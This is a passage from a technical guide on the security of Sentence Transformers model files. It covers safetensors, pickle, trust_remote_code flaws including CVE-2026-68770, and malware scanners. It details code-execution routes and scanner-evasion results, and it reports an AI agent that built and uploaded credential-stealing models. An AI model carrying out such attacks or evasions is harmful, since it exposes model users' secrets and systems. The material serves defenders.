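The file for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has the same structure with many more entries. The largest is the table that gives each token its starting vector. It has 30,522 rows of 384 four-byte numbers and takes up 46.9 megabytes, slightly more than half the file.

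To load the file, the library reads the length, parses the header, checks that the positions fit together and copies the numbers. The format has no field for a function and no instruction to call one. An attacker could name a tensor "os.system", after a Python function that runs shell commands, but the library would only load an array of numbers under that name, which the network would not use.

Pickle can save almost any Python object, but safetensors can save only tensors and a little descriptive text. A safetensors file therefore doesn't define the network's architecture, which for an embedding model comes from config.json and code in the Transformers library.

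### The 2023 audit

Even when a file format cannot contain code, the library that reads it can have security flaws. In March 2023, two consultants from Trail of Bits examined the safetensors library for EleutherAI, an AI research group. The resulting report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), lists ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity. None allowed a safetensors file to run code in the library's own reader. Two findings involved running code elsewhere, one in outdated versions of other packages that the library might install and one in a script for converting pickle files.

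The library checked that each tensor started where the previous one ended, but not that the file stopped after the last tensor, so anyone could append a second file. Dahlgren and colleagues made safetensors files that were also valid in other formats, including PDF, ZIP and the format of Keras, another machine-learning library. The audit report, a PDF that also opened as a ZIP archive, contained four examples. An attacker could make two programs load different models from the same file. A team might test the safetensors model and then deploy the Keras one, and the digest would match both times.

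Hugging Face changed the library to reject any file with extra data at the end. This would stop the method in Düzgün's main case, where the trojan came after the last tensor of a GGUF file. An attacker could still declare the trojan as an additional tensor, and the library would accept the file, but something else would have to extract and run the trojan.

The header allowed a similar trick because JSON does not define what happens when a name appears twice. The official library rejects such a file, but some independent readers keep the first entry and some keep the last, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation, which does not change how the independent readers behave. A team that checks a model with one reader should deploy it with the same one.

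By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The remaining one, which was minor, is that the library still accepts empty tensors, because PyTorch produces them and rejecting them would break existing models.

### What a safetensors file leaves open

The numbers in the file can be wrong. In the 72-byte example, changing byte 67 from 3F to BF turns 0.5 into −0.5. The file is still valid and 72 bytes long, and the library loads it without an error. The format has no built-in digest that would reveal the change.

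The library also accepts non-ordinary values such as infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of calculations like zero divided by zero). A single NaN in the wrong layer can spread through the calculation until all 384 entries of a vector are NaN. Dahlgren and colleagues reported this behavior, and Hugging Face documented it but did not change it. Such damage is at least easy to detect by embedding a few sentences and looking at the output.

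Safetensors also doesn't make the other files in the folder safe. A repository with a good model.safetensors can also contain a malicious pytorch_model.bin, a pickle file that some programs may load instead. It can also contain Python files that run when the model loads.

### Which file Sentence Transformers loads

Sentence Transformers now saves weights as safetensors and writes no pickle file. When loading a model, it lets Transformers choose the weights file. A Sentence Transformers developer tested this with a repository that had both formats, and Transformers loaded only the safetensors file.

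If a repository has no safetensors file, Transformers has traditionally fallen back to pytorch_model.bin, and it is prudent to assume that it still does. The user gets a working model either way and may not notice which file it came from. To turn the fallback into an error, the user can pass an option through to Transformers:

```python
model = SentenceTransformer(
    "sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2",
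    model_kwargs={"use_safetensors": True},
)
```

This is enough for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, because Transformer is its only step with weights. Some models have other steps with weights, such as the Dense step in LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model. Dense is an extra layer with a weights file in its own subfolder. The option above does not control how Sentence Transformers reads that file, because it applies to the Transformer step. Steps like Dense once used only pytorch_model.bin. A change that its developer described on GitHub added a safetensors option to those that still lacked one. Repositories from before that change may still have a safetensors file in the top folder and a pickle file in a subfolder.

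A more thorough approach is to download the model into an empty folder, using a filter that excludes pickle files (.bin, .pt, .pth and .pkl) in every subfolder, and then load it from there without network access. If the model needs one of the excluded files, loading fails, and the team can decide how to handle that file. This works with any version of the library, since a program can't fall back to a file that isn't there.

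The sentence-transformers version matters more when a team has to load a pickle. According to Snyk's *sentence-transformers@2.5.1 vulnerabilities*, an entry in a security company's database, releases before 3.1.0 called torch.load without the restricted loader, which meant unrestricted pickle loading on PyTorch versions older than 2.6. Teams are often slow to upgrade the library, so a fix in the newest version can take a long time to reach everyone. The *sentence-transformers* page on pepy.tech, a site that tracks Python package downloads, lists 5.1.2 as the most downloaded version over the last quarter, with 18.7% of the total, although version 6 was already available. Version 5.1.2 is well past the vulnerable releases.

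### Converting a pickle

Converting a pickle to safetensors removes the instructions and keeps the numbers. But the conversion requires loading the pickle, which runs any code it contains on the machine doing the conversion. Dahlgren and colleagues found this problem in the library's conversion script, which called torch.load without weights_only. They did not know whether the Hub used the script, so they left the severity undetermined. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation.

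The researchers who impersonated the Hub's conversion bot in 2024 exploited the same weakness. The bot had to load pickles to convert them, so a malicious model could run code inside the service. Any altered weights an attacker sent from the bot's account would have been in the safe format and contained no code for a reader or scanner to find.

Users of a converted file therefore have to trust whoever converted it, as well as the original publisher. For example, the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 repository began with older formats, and the history in Protect AI's *sentence-transformers / all-MiniLM-L6-v2* includes a later entry, "Adding safetensors variant of this model", under the name of Aarsen, the library's maintainer. The publisher and the person who accepted this conversion belong to the same project, so users aren't trusting anyone new, as they would be if a stranger had converted the model and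 uploaded it under another account.

Loading both files and comparing their tensors shows whether a conversion from pickle to safetensors is faithful. Comparing digests doesn't work, because the files differ even when their numbers are the same. The comparison should run on a machine with no passwords, tokens or network access, using PyTorch 2.10.0 or later with weights_only=True. Every tensor name, shape and number should match. Conversion copies numbers without rounding them, so even a small difference needs an explanation, such as a deliberate change to a smaller number type. A perfect match shows that the conversion didn't change the weights, but the weights in the pickle may already have been bad.

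A team that has only a pickle can convert it to safetensors on the same kind of machine and then discard the pickle, so production servers never have to load it.

### ONNX and OpenVINO files

Sentence Transformers uses PyTorch by default, but a user can pass backend="onnx" or backend="openvino" to run the model with other software, often for speed. ONNX files use Protocol Buffers, a general format for structured data, and Trail of Bits recommended ONNX as an alternative to pickle. OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, uses an XML file that describes the network and a .bin file of raw numbers. That .bin file is not a pickle, but it has the same extension as pytorch_model.bin, so a filter that excludes every .bin file will also remove it.

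ONNX and OpenVINO files fall between pickle and safetensors in risk. They describe the network's calculations as well as its weights, so an attacker who edits one can add, remove or reroute a step without touching config.json. The calculations are limited to a fixed set of mathematical operations, whereas a pickle file can call any Python function. Kellas and colleagues note that some operations ONNX permits could be abused in particular settings, but they knew of no real attack. The ONNX and OpenVINO runtimes must also interpret a whole network description, which leaves more room for bugs than copying weights does.

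Choosing one of these backends doesn't necessarily avoid pickle either. If the repository has no ONNX file, Sentence Transformers loads the PyTorch weights and converts them to ONNX. If those weights exist only as a pickle, loading them executes the pickle.

An ONNX file can also be harder to compare with the original than a safetensors file. The repository for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has several ONNX versions, including model_qint8_arm64.onnx, which stores weights as 8-bit integers to save space and time. Its weights should therefore differ from those in model.safetensors, and an exact comparison would fail even if nobody had tampered with the file. A team can instead embed a few hundred sentences with both versions and check that each pair of vectors has a cosine similarity close to 1. This would catch a broken conversion or a crude alteration, but it could miss a change that affects only a few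 words.

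## Code started by a model's configuration files

Loading a model folder can run an attacker's code even if the weights are in safetensors format and the folder contains no pickle files. The configuration files are JSON, which cannot call functions, but some entries name Python classes. The library looks up each name, imports the file that defines the class, and uses the class to build the model. Python runs a file's top-level code on import, so whoever controls the name can influence what the program executes.

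### How a text file selects code

In modules.json, each step of the model has a "type" entry that names its class. The pooling step of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has this one:

```json
"type": "sentence_transformers.sentence_transformer.modules.pooling.Pooling"
```

If a step's "type" starts with "sentence_transformers.", its class comes from the library the user installed. Model authors can also write their own steps. One example from Sentence Transformers is DecayMeanPooling, which averages the token vectors and then shrinks the later entries of the result. The author saves the class in the model's folder as decay_pooling.py and changes "type" to "decay_pooling.DecayMeanPooling". Anyone who loads the model and allows custom code then runs decay_pooling.py.

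An attacker can do the same by adding one Python file and editing one line of modules.json. Code at the top of the file runs once, while the model loads. The class's forward method runs each time the model embeds a text, so malicious code there could also send data about those texts to the attacker or change the vectors of selected texts.

The Python file can be in a different repository from the model. An entry such as "my-user/my-model-implementation--decay_pooling.DecayMeanPooling" makes the library fetch decay_pooling.py from the repository named before the two hyphens. This lets an author maintain one copy of the code for several models, but it also means that someone can read every file in a model's folder without seeing the code that the model runs. The second repository has its own owner and history, so pinning the model's commit does not pin the code.

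Transformers has its own way to select code. An auto_map entry in config.json matches the library's general class names to classes in the model's own files:

```json
"auto_map": {
  "AutoModel": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"
}
```

A program that loads an AutoModel through Transformers then gets ExampleModel from modeling_example.py. The two-hyphen form works here too. A reviewer has to check both modules.json and config.json because either file can select code on its own.

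Transformers scans a custom file before running it, but only to check whether the packages it imports are installed. A credential stealer that uses only Python's standard library would pass this check.

### What trust_remote_code permits

The trust_remote_code setting, which allows a model's configuration files to start code, is off by default. Comments in the Sentence Transformers source code advise setting it to True only for repositories "you trust and in which you have read the code". The setting doesn't restrict what the code can do once it is running, so the code can read any file, password or network address that the program loading the model can reach.

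Some good embedding models need custom code because the standard libraries did not include their network or one of their steps when the models were released. Llama Stack's *inline::sentence-transformers*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building AI applications, gives nomic-embed-text-v1.5 as an example. This need can disappear later. In *rm rf remote code and add notice*, an edit to that model's repository, Nomic AI told users that they would no longer need the `trust_remote_code=True` flag from Transformers 5.5.0 and Sentence Transformers 5.3.0 onward. Many programs probably still set the flag, because they work just as well with it after the model has stopped needing it.

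Custom code also needs maintenance. Before Sentence Transformers 5.4 came out, the library's maintainer, tomaarsen, proposed changes to the embedding model cde-small-v1 to keep it compatible (*Integrate with Sentence Transformers v5.4*). A team that has reviewed and frozen a model's code may therefore have to either stay on an old version of the library or review new code.

Allowing one model's custom code to run can affect other models in the same program. Isotr0py (2025) loaded gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, an embedding model from Alibaba, with trust_remote_code=True, and its custom code replaced the standard Qwen2 code in Transformers. When the same program later loaded an ordinary Qwen2 model with trust_remote_code=False, it still used the custom code. Isotr0py proposed a change to prevent such replacements. But even with that fix, custom code runs in the same process as other models and can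 be written to alter them, so a service that needs such a model is safer running it in a separate process.

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses only standard steps and a standard network, and has never needed the flag. If a copy of it stops with a request for trust_remote_code=True, someone has changed it. The Qwen2 campaign depended on administrators who set the flag anyway.

### CVE-2026-68770

Until August 2026, Sentence Transformers ignored `trust_remote_code=False` for many models loaded from disk. This security flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2026-68770. VulnCheck's *sentence-transformers Arbitrary Code Execution on Local Model Load Despite trust_remote_code=False* credits Bofei Chen with the discovery.

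The error was in a function called import_module_class, which turns a "type" entry into a class. If the name started with "sentence_transformers.", the function imported it from the library. Otherwise it tested this condition before loading code from the model:

```python
trust_remote_code or os.path.exists(model_name_or_path)
```

The condition joined its two halves with "or", and the second half is true whenever the model's name is a path that exists on the machine. A local folder therefore satisfied the condition whatever the user had chosen. An attacker who could write to a model's folder could add a Python file and name it in modules.json, and the file would run when a program called SentenceTransformer(path, trust_remote_code=False).

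The Sentence Transformers developers did this on purpose. They explain in a comment in the version 5.6.0 source code that a user with a local folder "already has the file on disk and is implicitly trusted". But having a file on disk does not mean that anyone has read it. The folder might be a download from a stranger, or a shared directory that many people can edit.

The code did not have to be on disk, because the condition tested only whether the folder existed, not where the class would come from. A local modules.json could name a class in a second repository, and the library would download that class from the Hub and run it. An attacker would need to change only one line of text on the victim's machine. Passing local_files_only=True would prevent the download, but the library could still run the file if it was already in the cache.

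Programs that load a model by its Hub name were less exposed, because a name such as "sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2" is not normally a path on the machine. But if the program's working directory contained a folder at that path, the affected versions would have loaded it instead of the Hub model and trusted its code too.

The flaw undermined the otherwise good advice to copy a reviewed model to company storage. A team that did this loaded the copy by path, so trust_remote_code=False did not protect the team from anyone who could write to that storage.

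Some users switched to local paths to avoid the `trust_remote_code` flag. In *Risks of Remote Code Execution*, a discussion about Stella, an embedding model with custom code, MeanBean-05 asked what setting `trust_remote_code=True` might expose them to. Aarsen replied that he had looked over the code and it seemed normal. He suggested downloading the repository or pinning a commit so that the code could not change unexpectedly. Another user then asked how to run the model with the flag off and was told to download it and load it from a local folder, which would be "like using your own model".

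Aarsen's reason for keeping a local copy is sound, since a frozen copy can't receive a malicious update. Keeping one to avoid the flag doesn't improve security, because the same code runs. Avoiding the flag this way could work only for code selected in modules.json, because Transformers requires the flag even for a local copy if auto_map selects the code. The person who gave the answer told others to read the Python files first, and added that the files had probably changed since Aarsen's review.

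### Two severity ratings

VulnCheck rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on version 4 of CVSS, the standard scoring system, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68770* gives it a version 3 score of 7.4, which the company classes as important. VulnCheck's assessment comes to 9.8 on the version 3 scale, 2.4 points above Red Hat's. NVD's *CVE-2026-68770 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, was published on July 31 without a score of its own.

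| | VulnCheck's assessment | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 score | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Where the attack comes from | The network | The local machine |
| Difficulty | Low | High |
| Action by the user | None | None |
| Damage if it succeeds | High | High |

Red Hat and VulnCheck agree about the damage but not about how an attacker gets in. Red Hat reasons that the attacker must first gain access to the machine to put a malicious model there. VulnCheck scores it as a network attack, although its description also starts with an attacker who can control or influence a folder on disk.

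Red Hat's reasoning fits a shared server better. It doesn't fit someone who downloads a stranger's model and loads it by path, as in the Stella discussion, because that attacker never needs access to the machine. But the victim does have to load the model, and neither assessment counts that. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives a score of 7.8 to a Transformers flaw that also requires the victim to load a malicious model. A score near that seems right for the download case. Red Hat describes its score as preliminary.

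For a particular team, the number matters less than who can write to its model folders. If only one administrator can write to them, and that person loads only reviewed models, the flaw adds little risk. If a web application lets customers upload models and then loads them by path, anyone with an account could have run code on its server.

### Which release fixed it

Security databases give conflicting information about whether version 5.6.0 fixes the vulnerability. *CVE-2026-68770* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's database, recommends updating to 5.6.0. VulnCheck lists versions up to 5.5.1 as affected, which also suggests that 5.6.0 is safe. Red Hat, however, warns that 5.6.0 "does NOT fix this vulnerability" and that it only adds a deprecation warning.

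Red Hat is right, because the source code of 5.6.0 still contains the faulty condition, along with a developer's note to remove it in version 6.0. The databases' maintainers probably thought the change that added the warning was the fix, and listed the first release that included it as the fixed version.

The warning was weak protection. In version 5.6.0, the library loads the custom class before issuing the warning, so the attacker's code has already run by the time the message appears. That code could also turn off Python's warnings, so the user would never see the message.

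Version 6.0 fixed the flaw. According to *misc*, a page of Sentence Transformers' reference documentation, loading any class from outside the library has required trust_remote_code=True since that version, for local folders as well as Hub repositories, and otherwise stops with an error. The release list in *sentence-transformers 6.2.0* (Reimers and Aarsen, 2026) shows that 6.0.0 came out on August 18, 2026, 18 days after the flaw became public. Versions 5.6.0, 5.6.1 and 5.7.0 are therefore still vulnerable, even though a tool that relies on Mend.io's entry would pass them. Version 5.1.2, the most downloaded in the last quarter, is also vulnerable.

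Version 6.0 also fixed a related weakness. In 5.6.0, if the library could not load a class from the model, or was not allowed to, it looked for an installed Python package of the same name. In *ModuleNotFoundError*, LeMoussel describes hitting this fallback in an older version while loading jina-embeddings-v3 with the flag on. The library looked for an installed package called custom_st and failed, because custom_st was part of the model. In 5.6.0 the fallback also worked with the flag off, so a modules.json file on the Hub could make the library import any package on the user's machine. This is less dangerous than running a stranger's file, because the attacker has to find something harmful that is already installed.

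Hugging Face's *Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* lists Transformers 5, PyTorch 2.2 or later, and version 1 of huggingface-hub, the library that downloads the files, as requirements for Sentence Transformers 6.0. These are minimums for compatibility, and some of the versions they allow have serious flaws of their own. Installing Sentence Transformers 6 on a machine with PyTorch 2.2 would normally leave PyTorch 2.2 in place, with both flaws in its restricted pickle loader. Upgrading all of these packages together is better.

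Red Hat found no practical mitigation apart from updating. But a team that is stuck on version 5 and uses only standard models can reject custom code before it calls the library. The following check reads the settings as plain text and imports nothing from the model:

```python
import json
from pathlib import Path

folder = Path("models/all-MiniLM-L6-v2")

def read(name):
    return json.loads((folder / name).read_text(encoding="utf-8"))

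for step in read("modules.json"):
    if not step["type"].startswith("sentence_transformers."):
        raise SystemExit("Custom step: " + step["type"])

for name in ("config.json", "tokenizer_config.json"):
    if "auto_map" in read(name):
        raise SystemExit("Custom code selected in " + name)
```

The genuine all-MiniLM-L6-v2 passes this check. The check should run just before loading, on the same copy of the files, because someone could edit the folder between the check and loading. It covers the usual selectors but not every setting that can start code.

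### A function name in the Dense step

The check would miss a setting in Dense, an extra layer in models such as LaBSE. Dense applies an activation function, a simple formula that transforms each number, and its config.json stores the function's Python name, such as "torch.nn.modules.activation.Tanh". The library used to import whatever name it found there. A malicious config.json could therefore trigger arbitrary imports while the model loaded, as the release notes in Sentence Transformers' *sentence-transformers 5.4.1* explain. This could happen even if the attacker added no Python file to the repository and the user didn't set the flag.

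Version 5.4.1, released on April 14, 2026, accepts only names that start with "torch." unless the user sets trust_remote_code=True. That prefix covers all of PyTorch, not just its activation functions, but excludes all other code on the machine.

The fix can change a model's vectors. If the library rejects an activation function, it gives a warning, uses Tanh instead, and continues loading. A harmless model with an unusual activation function will then return vectors with the right number of dimensions but the wrong values. Teams that use a model with a Dense step should check for this warning after upgrading. The fix does not affect all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has no Dense step.

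### Flaws in Transformers

Sentence Transformers uses Transformers to read config.json and build the network, so flaws in Transformers can affect embedding models too. Three such flaws became public between May and September 2026.

CVE-2026-4372 involved a field called `_attn_implementation_internal`, which selects the kernel (optimized code) that computes attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another. Transformers was supposed to set this field itself, but *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) explains that the library copied settings from `config.json` into its internal objects, including private fields. An attacker could put the name of a Hub repository in this field, and Transformers would download and import that repository's code even with `trust_remote_code` set to `False`.

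TuxCare lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Underhill adds that the machine must also have the optional kernels package, which is common on servers with graphics cards. Pluto, the company that later traced the Qwen2 campaign, found the flaw and counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the patch. As with model downloads, this is not a count of machines, and many of those installations would not have had the kernels package. Sentence Transformers 6 accepts any version of Transformers from 5.0.0 up to 6, so having it installed does not guarantee that Transformers has the fix.

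TuxCare's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a simpler mistake involving LightGlue, a type of network that matches points between two images. When Transformers 5.2.0 loaded a LightGlue model, it replaced the user's trust_remote_code setting with the value in the model's own config.json, so an attacker could use that file to permit the model's code to run. Although LightGlue isn't used for text search, an attacker could upload a supposed embedding model whose config.json specifies LightGlue, because that file also determines which type of network Transformers builds. TuxCare's advisory, last updated on June 3, lists no fixed version.

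CVE-2026-80047 is less serious because it writes code to disk without running it. A repository can include a file called custom_generate/generate.py, which changes how a model generates text. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 copied this file into the user's cache before checking for permission. The file stayed there even if the user refused, and a later load with permission might run it. Embedding models don't normally use the affected text-generation function, but a server that runs both embedding and text-generation models may share one cache between them.

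CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, notified Hugging Face on August 4. It had received no statement and knew of no patch when it published the flaw on September 1. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that Transformers had reached version 5.22.0 by October 29. Versions above 5.8.1 may still be vulnerable, because CERT/CC gave 5.8.1 as the end of the affected range but also said that no patch existed. In the meantime, CERT/CC recommends inspecting or clearing the folder ~/.cache/huggingface/modules from time to time.

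Transformers had the same flaw as Sentence Transformers in how it handled local folders. According to Hugging Face's code change *Require trust_remote_code to run a local-directory custom_generate*, the library treated any existing path as trusted, so a program could run generate.py from a local folder without the flag. The change makes the flag compulsory for local folders too.

| Flaw | What got around the user's choice | Affected versions | Status |
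|---|---|---|---|
| Dense activation function | A function name in the step's config.json | Sentence Transformers before 5.4.1 | Fixed in 5.4.1 |
| CVE-2026-68770 | The existence of a local path | Sentence Transformers before 6.0.0 | Fixed in 6.0.0; 5.6.0 only warns |
| CVE-2026-4372 | A private field in config.json | Transformers before 5.3.0, with the kernels package | Fixed in 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | A trust_remote_code value in config.json | Transformers 5.2.0 | No fixed version in TuxCare's advisory of June 3 |
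| CVE-2026-80047 | A file copy that came before the permission check | Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | No patch as of September 1 |

A model's files can reasonably request custom code, but only the user should be able to approve it, and most of these flaws break that rule. In LightGlue's case, the approval came from the same file as the request. The kernel field and the activation function let a settings file select code that the libraries ran without asking for approval. In CVE-2026-68770, the folder's location took the place of approval. In CVE-2026-80047, the library did ask the user, but too late to keep the file off the disk.

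Developers have mostly fixed these settings one at a time, and config.json has many settings. Sentence Transformers 6.0 applies a broader rule that blocks every step from outside the library unless the user has agreed, including steps that nobody has abused yet. However, the rule covers only the classes of a model's steps, and Transformers still interprets the rest of config.json by its own rules. A team that loads models from strangers therefore shouldn't rely on trust_remote_code=False alone. The team can first load them on a machine with no passwords and no network access.

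### Credential-stealing models made by an AI agent

The fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that leaked its operator's secrets in November 2026 used auto_map as its main attack route. Its config.json pointed to Python files with names such as modeling_evil.py. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was part of a hacking tool called ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (Landymore, 2026) reports that attackers have used ARTEX against companies and governments. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

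The agent gave the model three ways to run the same kind of theft:

| Way in | What stops it |
|---|---|
| auto_map in config.json, pointing to malicious Python files | Leaving trust_remote_code off |
| Two malicious pickle files | The default settings of PyTorch 2.6 or later |
| A chat template that tries to escape from the template software | The restricted template software in Transformers, though some other servers use an unrestricted version |

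On an up-to-date machine that loads models through Transformers, only the first method could work, and only with the user's permission. It ran before the program read any weights.

The program collected environment variables, where many services keep their passwords and keys. It also collected the access token for Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers, and details of the machine and its graphics cards. It then used an access token stored in the malicious code to upload everything as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that lets its servers contact only approved sites would probably not have blocked the upload, because the servers need access to Hugging Face to download models.

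The test run exposed the operator's OpenAI key, database password and a task list showing that the agent was also running a phishing server. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe how tokenizers load. Five hours after the first model, the same account, under a new name, published "mistral-7b-utterance", which contained no weights and therefore no pickle for a scanner to find. Hugging Face showed no warning on it. This version looked for the Hugging Face cache, a particular folder of models and the settings of several databases, which suggests that it targeted one specific model-serving platform.

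Both models imitated language models, but an embedding service would have been just as useful to the attacker, since it often holds the password to the database where it stores its vectors. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking requests that upload files to it. That would have stopped this program from sending anything out, but a version that used another site would need a different block. Keeping passwords out of the process that loads the model protects them wherever the attacker sends the data.

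## What malware scanners find and miss

A scanner is a program that inspects model files for malicious content. It can keep a team from loading a malicious model, whereas an isolated machine limits the damage if they do load it. Most scanners inspect the files without loading the model, so they take little compute and are fairly safe to run.

### How scanners inspect a model

Most pickle scanners start by listing the functions that a file imports. A pickle has to name a function before calling it, so a scanner can collect the names by reading the instructions without running them. Python's pickletools module can read pickles this way, and Hugging Face's scan uses it. For the Greeting example, the list would have one entry, builtins.print.

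The scanner then compares the names with a list of either forbidden or allowed functions. With a forbidden list, it flags only functions known to be dangerous, such as exec, while with an allowed list, it flags everything except functions known to be safe. The function print would probably be on neither list, so a scanner with a forbidden list would pass the harmless Greeting file and one with an allowed list would flag it, in both cases without establishing whether the file is harmful.

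Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, explain why lists of forbidden functions and lists of allowed functions both fall short. Forbidden lists have gaps because many functions in Python's packages call dangerous ones internally, and nobody has listed them all. Allowed lists produce false alarms because every machine-learning library needs its own functions and keeps adding more. The import scan on the Hub uses both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge anything on neither, but Liu and colleagues point out that users often don't know enough to do that.

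Antivirus programs such as ClamAV search files of any type for patterns from known malware. They can recognize an old Windows trojan inside a model folder, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits.

Other tools analyse the code itself. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, code inside a weights file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds and checks what it could do. A tool can apply the same kind of analysis to the Python files that come with a model. A few scanners run the model in an isolated environment and record its system calls. This takes more computing power and shows only what the code does during that run.

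| Tool | Main method | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| picklescan | Compares imports with a list, mainly of forbidden functions | Pickles |
| ModelScan | Compares functions with a forbidden list | Pickles and two formats from Keras and TensorFlow |
| Fickling | Compares imports with an allowed list | Pickles |
| ClamAV | Matches known malware | Any file |
| JFrog Xray | Finds code, then analyses it | Nine formats, including pickle, NumPy and GGUF |
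| ModelTracer | Loads the model and records its system calls | Models it can load |

Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the company's switch to an allowlist of imports. Its engineers had found a file on the Hub with dangerous imports that no scanner there had flagged, and they thought a complete blocklist was impossible in practice.

For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, these scanners can examine pytorch_model.bin but have almost nothing to check in model.safetensors, which has no imports. None of them would flag a tokenizer.json in which someone had swapped "approved" and "rejected", because the file would still be ordinary JSON with no code in it.

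### What a "safe" label on the Hub means

The Hub scans every file at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco provides the scanning platform, which uses an updated version of ClamAV. But according to KIberblick, which cites Hugging Face's documentation, the virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. Such a limit wouldn't affect all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but the weights of an embedding model with billions of parameters could easily exceed it.

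For pickles, the Hub also lists the imports beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. JFrog and Protect AI add results from their own scanners, and the results can differ. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Hugging Face may mark a model "Dangerous" when JFrog does not call it malicious, and vice versa.

A file with no badge may still be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have ended in an error, so a missing badge does not mean the file passed. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that when the fake Qwen2 model from March was discovered after three days on the Hub, every scanner there had either returned "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. Sentence Transformers does not check badges before downloading a model, so a program can fetch a file before its scans finish.

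The label also reflects only the repository's current state. If the owner deletes a flagged file, the repository is shown as safe again, but a user who has pinned an earlier commit may still receive the file. Results can also change as scanners gain new detection modules. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists four that the company added after it began scanning the Hub in October 2024, so a file that passed that autumn might fail today.

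A "safe" label therefore means the completed scans found nothing they were built to detect. Hugging Face calls its pickle scan "not 100% foolproof", says it does not actively audit Python packages, and describes its lists of safe and unsafe imports as a best effort.

Labels can also wrongly mark a safe model as unsafe. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, the publishers of a model that rates the severity of software flaws asked how to report a warning they were "pretty sure" was mistaken. The reply pointed them to the same disclaimer.

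### Old malware and new tricks

Scanners do well against the kinds of malicious models that their developers have already studied. *Models Are Codes* (2024) introduced MalHug, a system for finding malicious code in models on the Hub. MalHug found 91 malicious models among roughly 760,000, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026). When Pradhan and colleagues ran current scanners on 85 of those models, picklescan and ModelScan each caught 84. Most of the 85 call exec, which is on nearly every forbidden list.

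Liu and colleagues, looking for what scanners would miss, found 22 ways in which five common machine-learning libraries can end up loading a pickle. Every scanner they tested missed 19 of these. The researchers also found 133 functions that an attacker could use in place of the forbidden ones, and even the best of the four scanners missed 89% of them. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which got past every scanner.

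The 89% figure is not the share of real malware that scanners miss, because Liu and colleagues were searching for gaps, and most attackers so far have not taken that much trouble. The gaps have been slow to close, though. Picklescan's makers and Protect AI, which makes ModelScan, acknowledged the reports in 2025. In the 2026 tests by Pradhan and colleagues, picklescan still caught only 7 of 57 models that used such functions, and ModelScan caught none. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader stopped all 57.

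### PickleBall's tailored lists

A single allowlist for every library will be either too short for some models or too permissive for others. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, avoids this by giving each library its own list of the classes its models use and the functions that rebuild objects of those classes. When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and permits only what is on that library's list. For example, models from an image-recognition library don't need functions that run shell commands, so a file that tries to call one won't load.

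PickleBall blocked about a fifth of the harmless models in its test, but PyTorch's restricted loader accepted 22% fewer of them than PickleBall. PickleBall's checks added about 2.6% to loading time.

PickleBall needs the library's source code and the name of the model's class, which makes it awkward to use on a hub with millions of models. Pradhan and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason. PickleBall suits a team that uses two or three libraries and has to accept pickles from them. *SafePickle* (2026) also objects to restricted loaders in general, because they have to load a file that might be harmful and might get around the restrictions. It proposes a machine-learning scanner instead, which uses more information about a pickle than its imports.

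### The ShadowPickle test

In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues tested a new family of attacks on five open-source tools. They took 1,000 popular text-generation models and made three malicious versions of each, one for each variant of the attack. They also ran the tools on 3,000 harmless models, so their results include false alarms:

| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 3,000 | Strongest variant caught, of 1,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
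|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 821 | 0 |

The strongest variant escaped detection 63% of the time on average across the five tools, but that average describes none of them well. Two tools caught nothing. Fickling caught everything but also flagged 94% of the harmless models, which would make its alarms nearly useless for this set of files.

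The zeros in the last column overstate how well picklescan and ModelScan avoid false alarms, because Pradhan and colleagues used only harmless models that the Hub's scanners had not flagged, and those scanners include close relatives of both tools. The restricted loader's 54 false alarms (1.8%) also depend on the sample. Kellas and colleagues found a 15.4% refusal rate among models made with many libraries, whereas the ShadowPickle set contained only text-generation models. A team should therefore measure false alarms on the kinds of models it uses.

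Unlike an ordinary malicious pickle, these attacks require the victim to install or download something besides the model, and two of the variants also require turning off PyTorch's restricted loader. Many people would follow such instructions if they appeared in a model card. A team that reviews a model should also review everything it would install by following the card.

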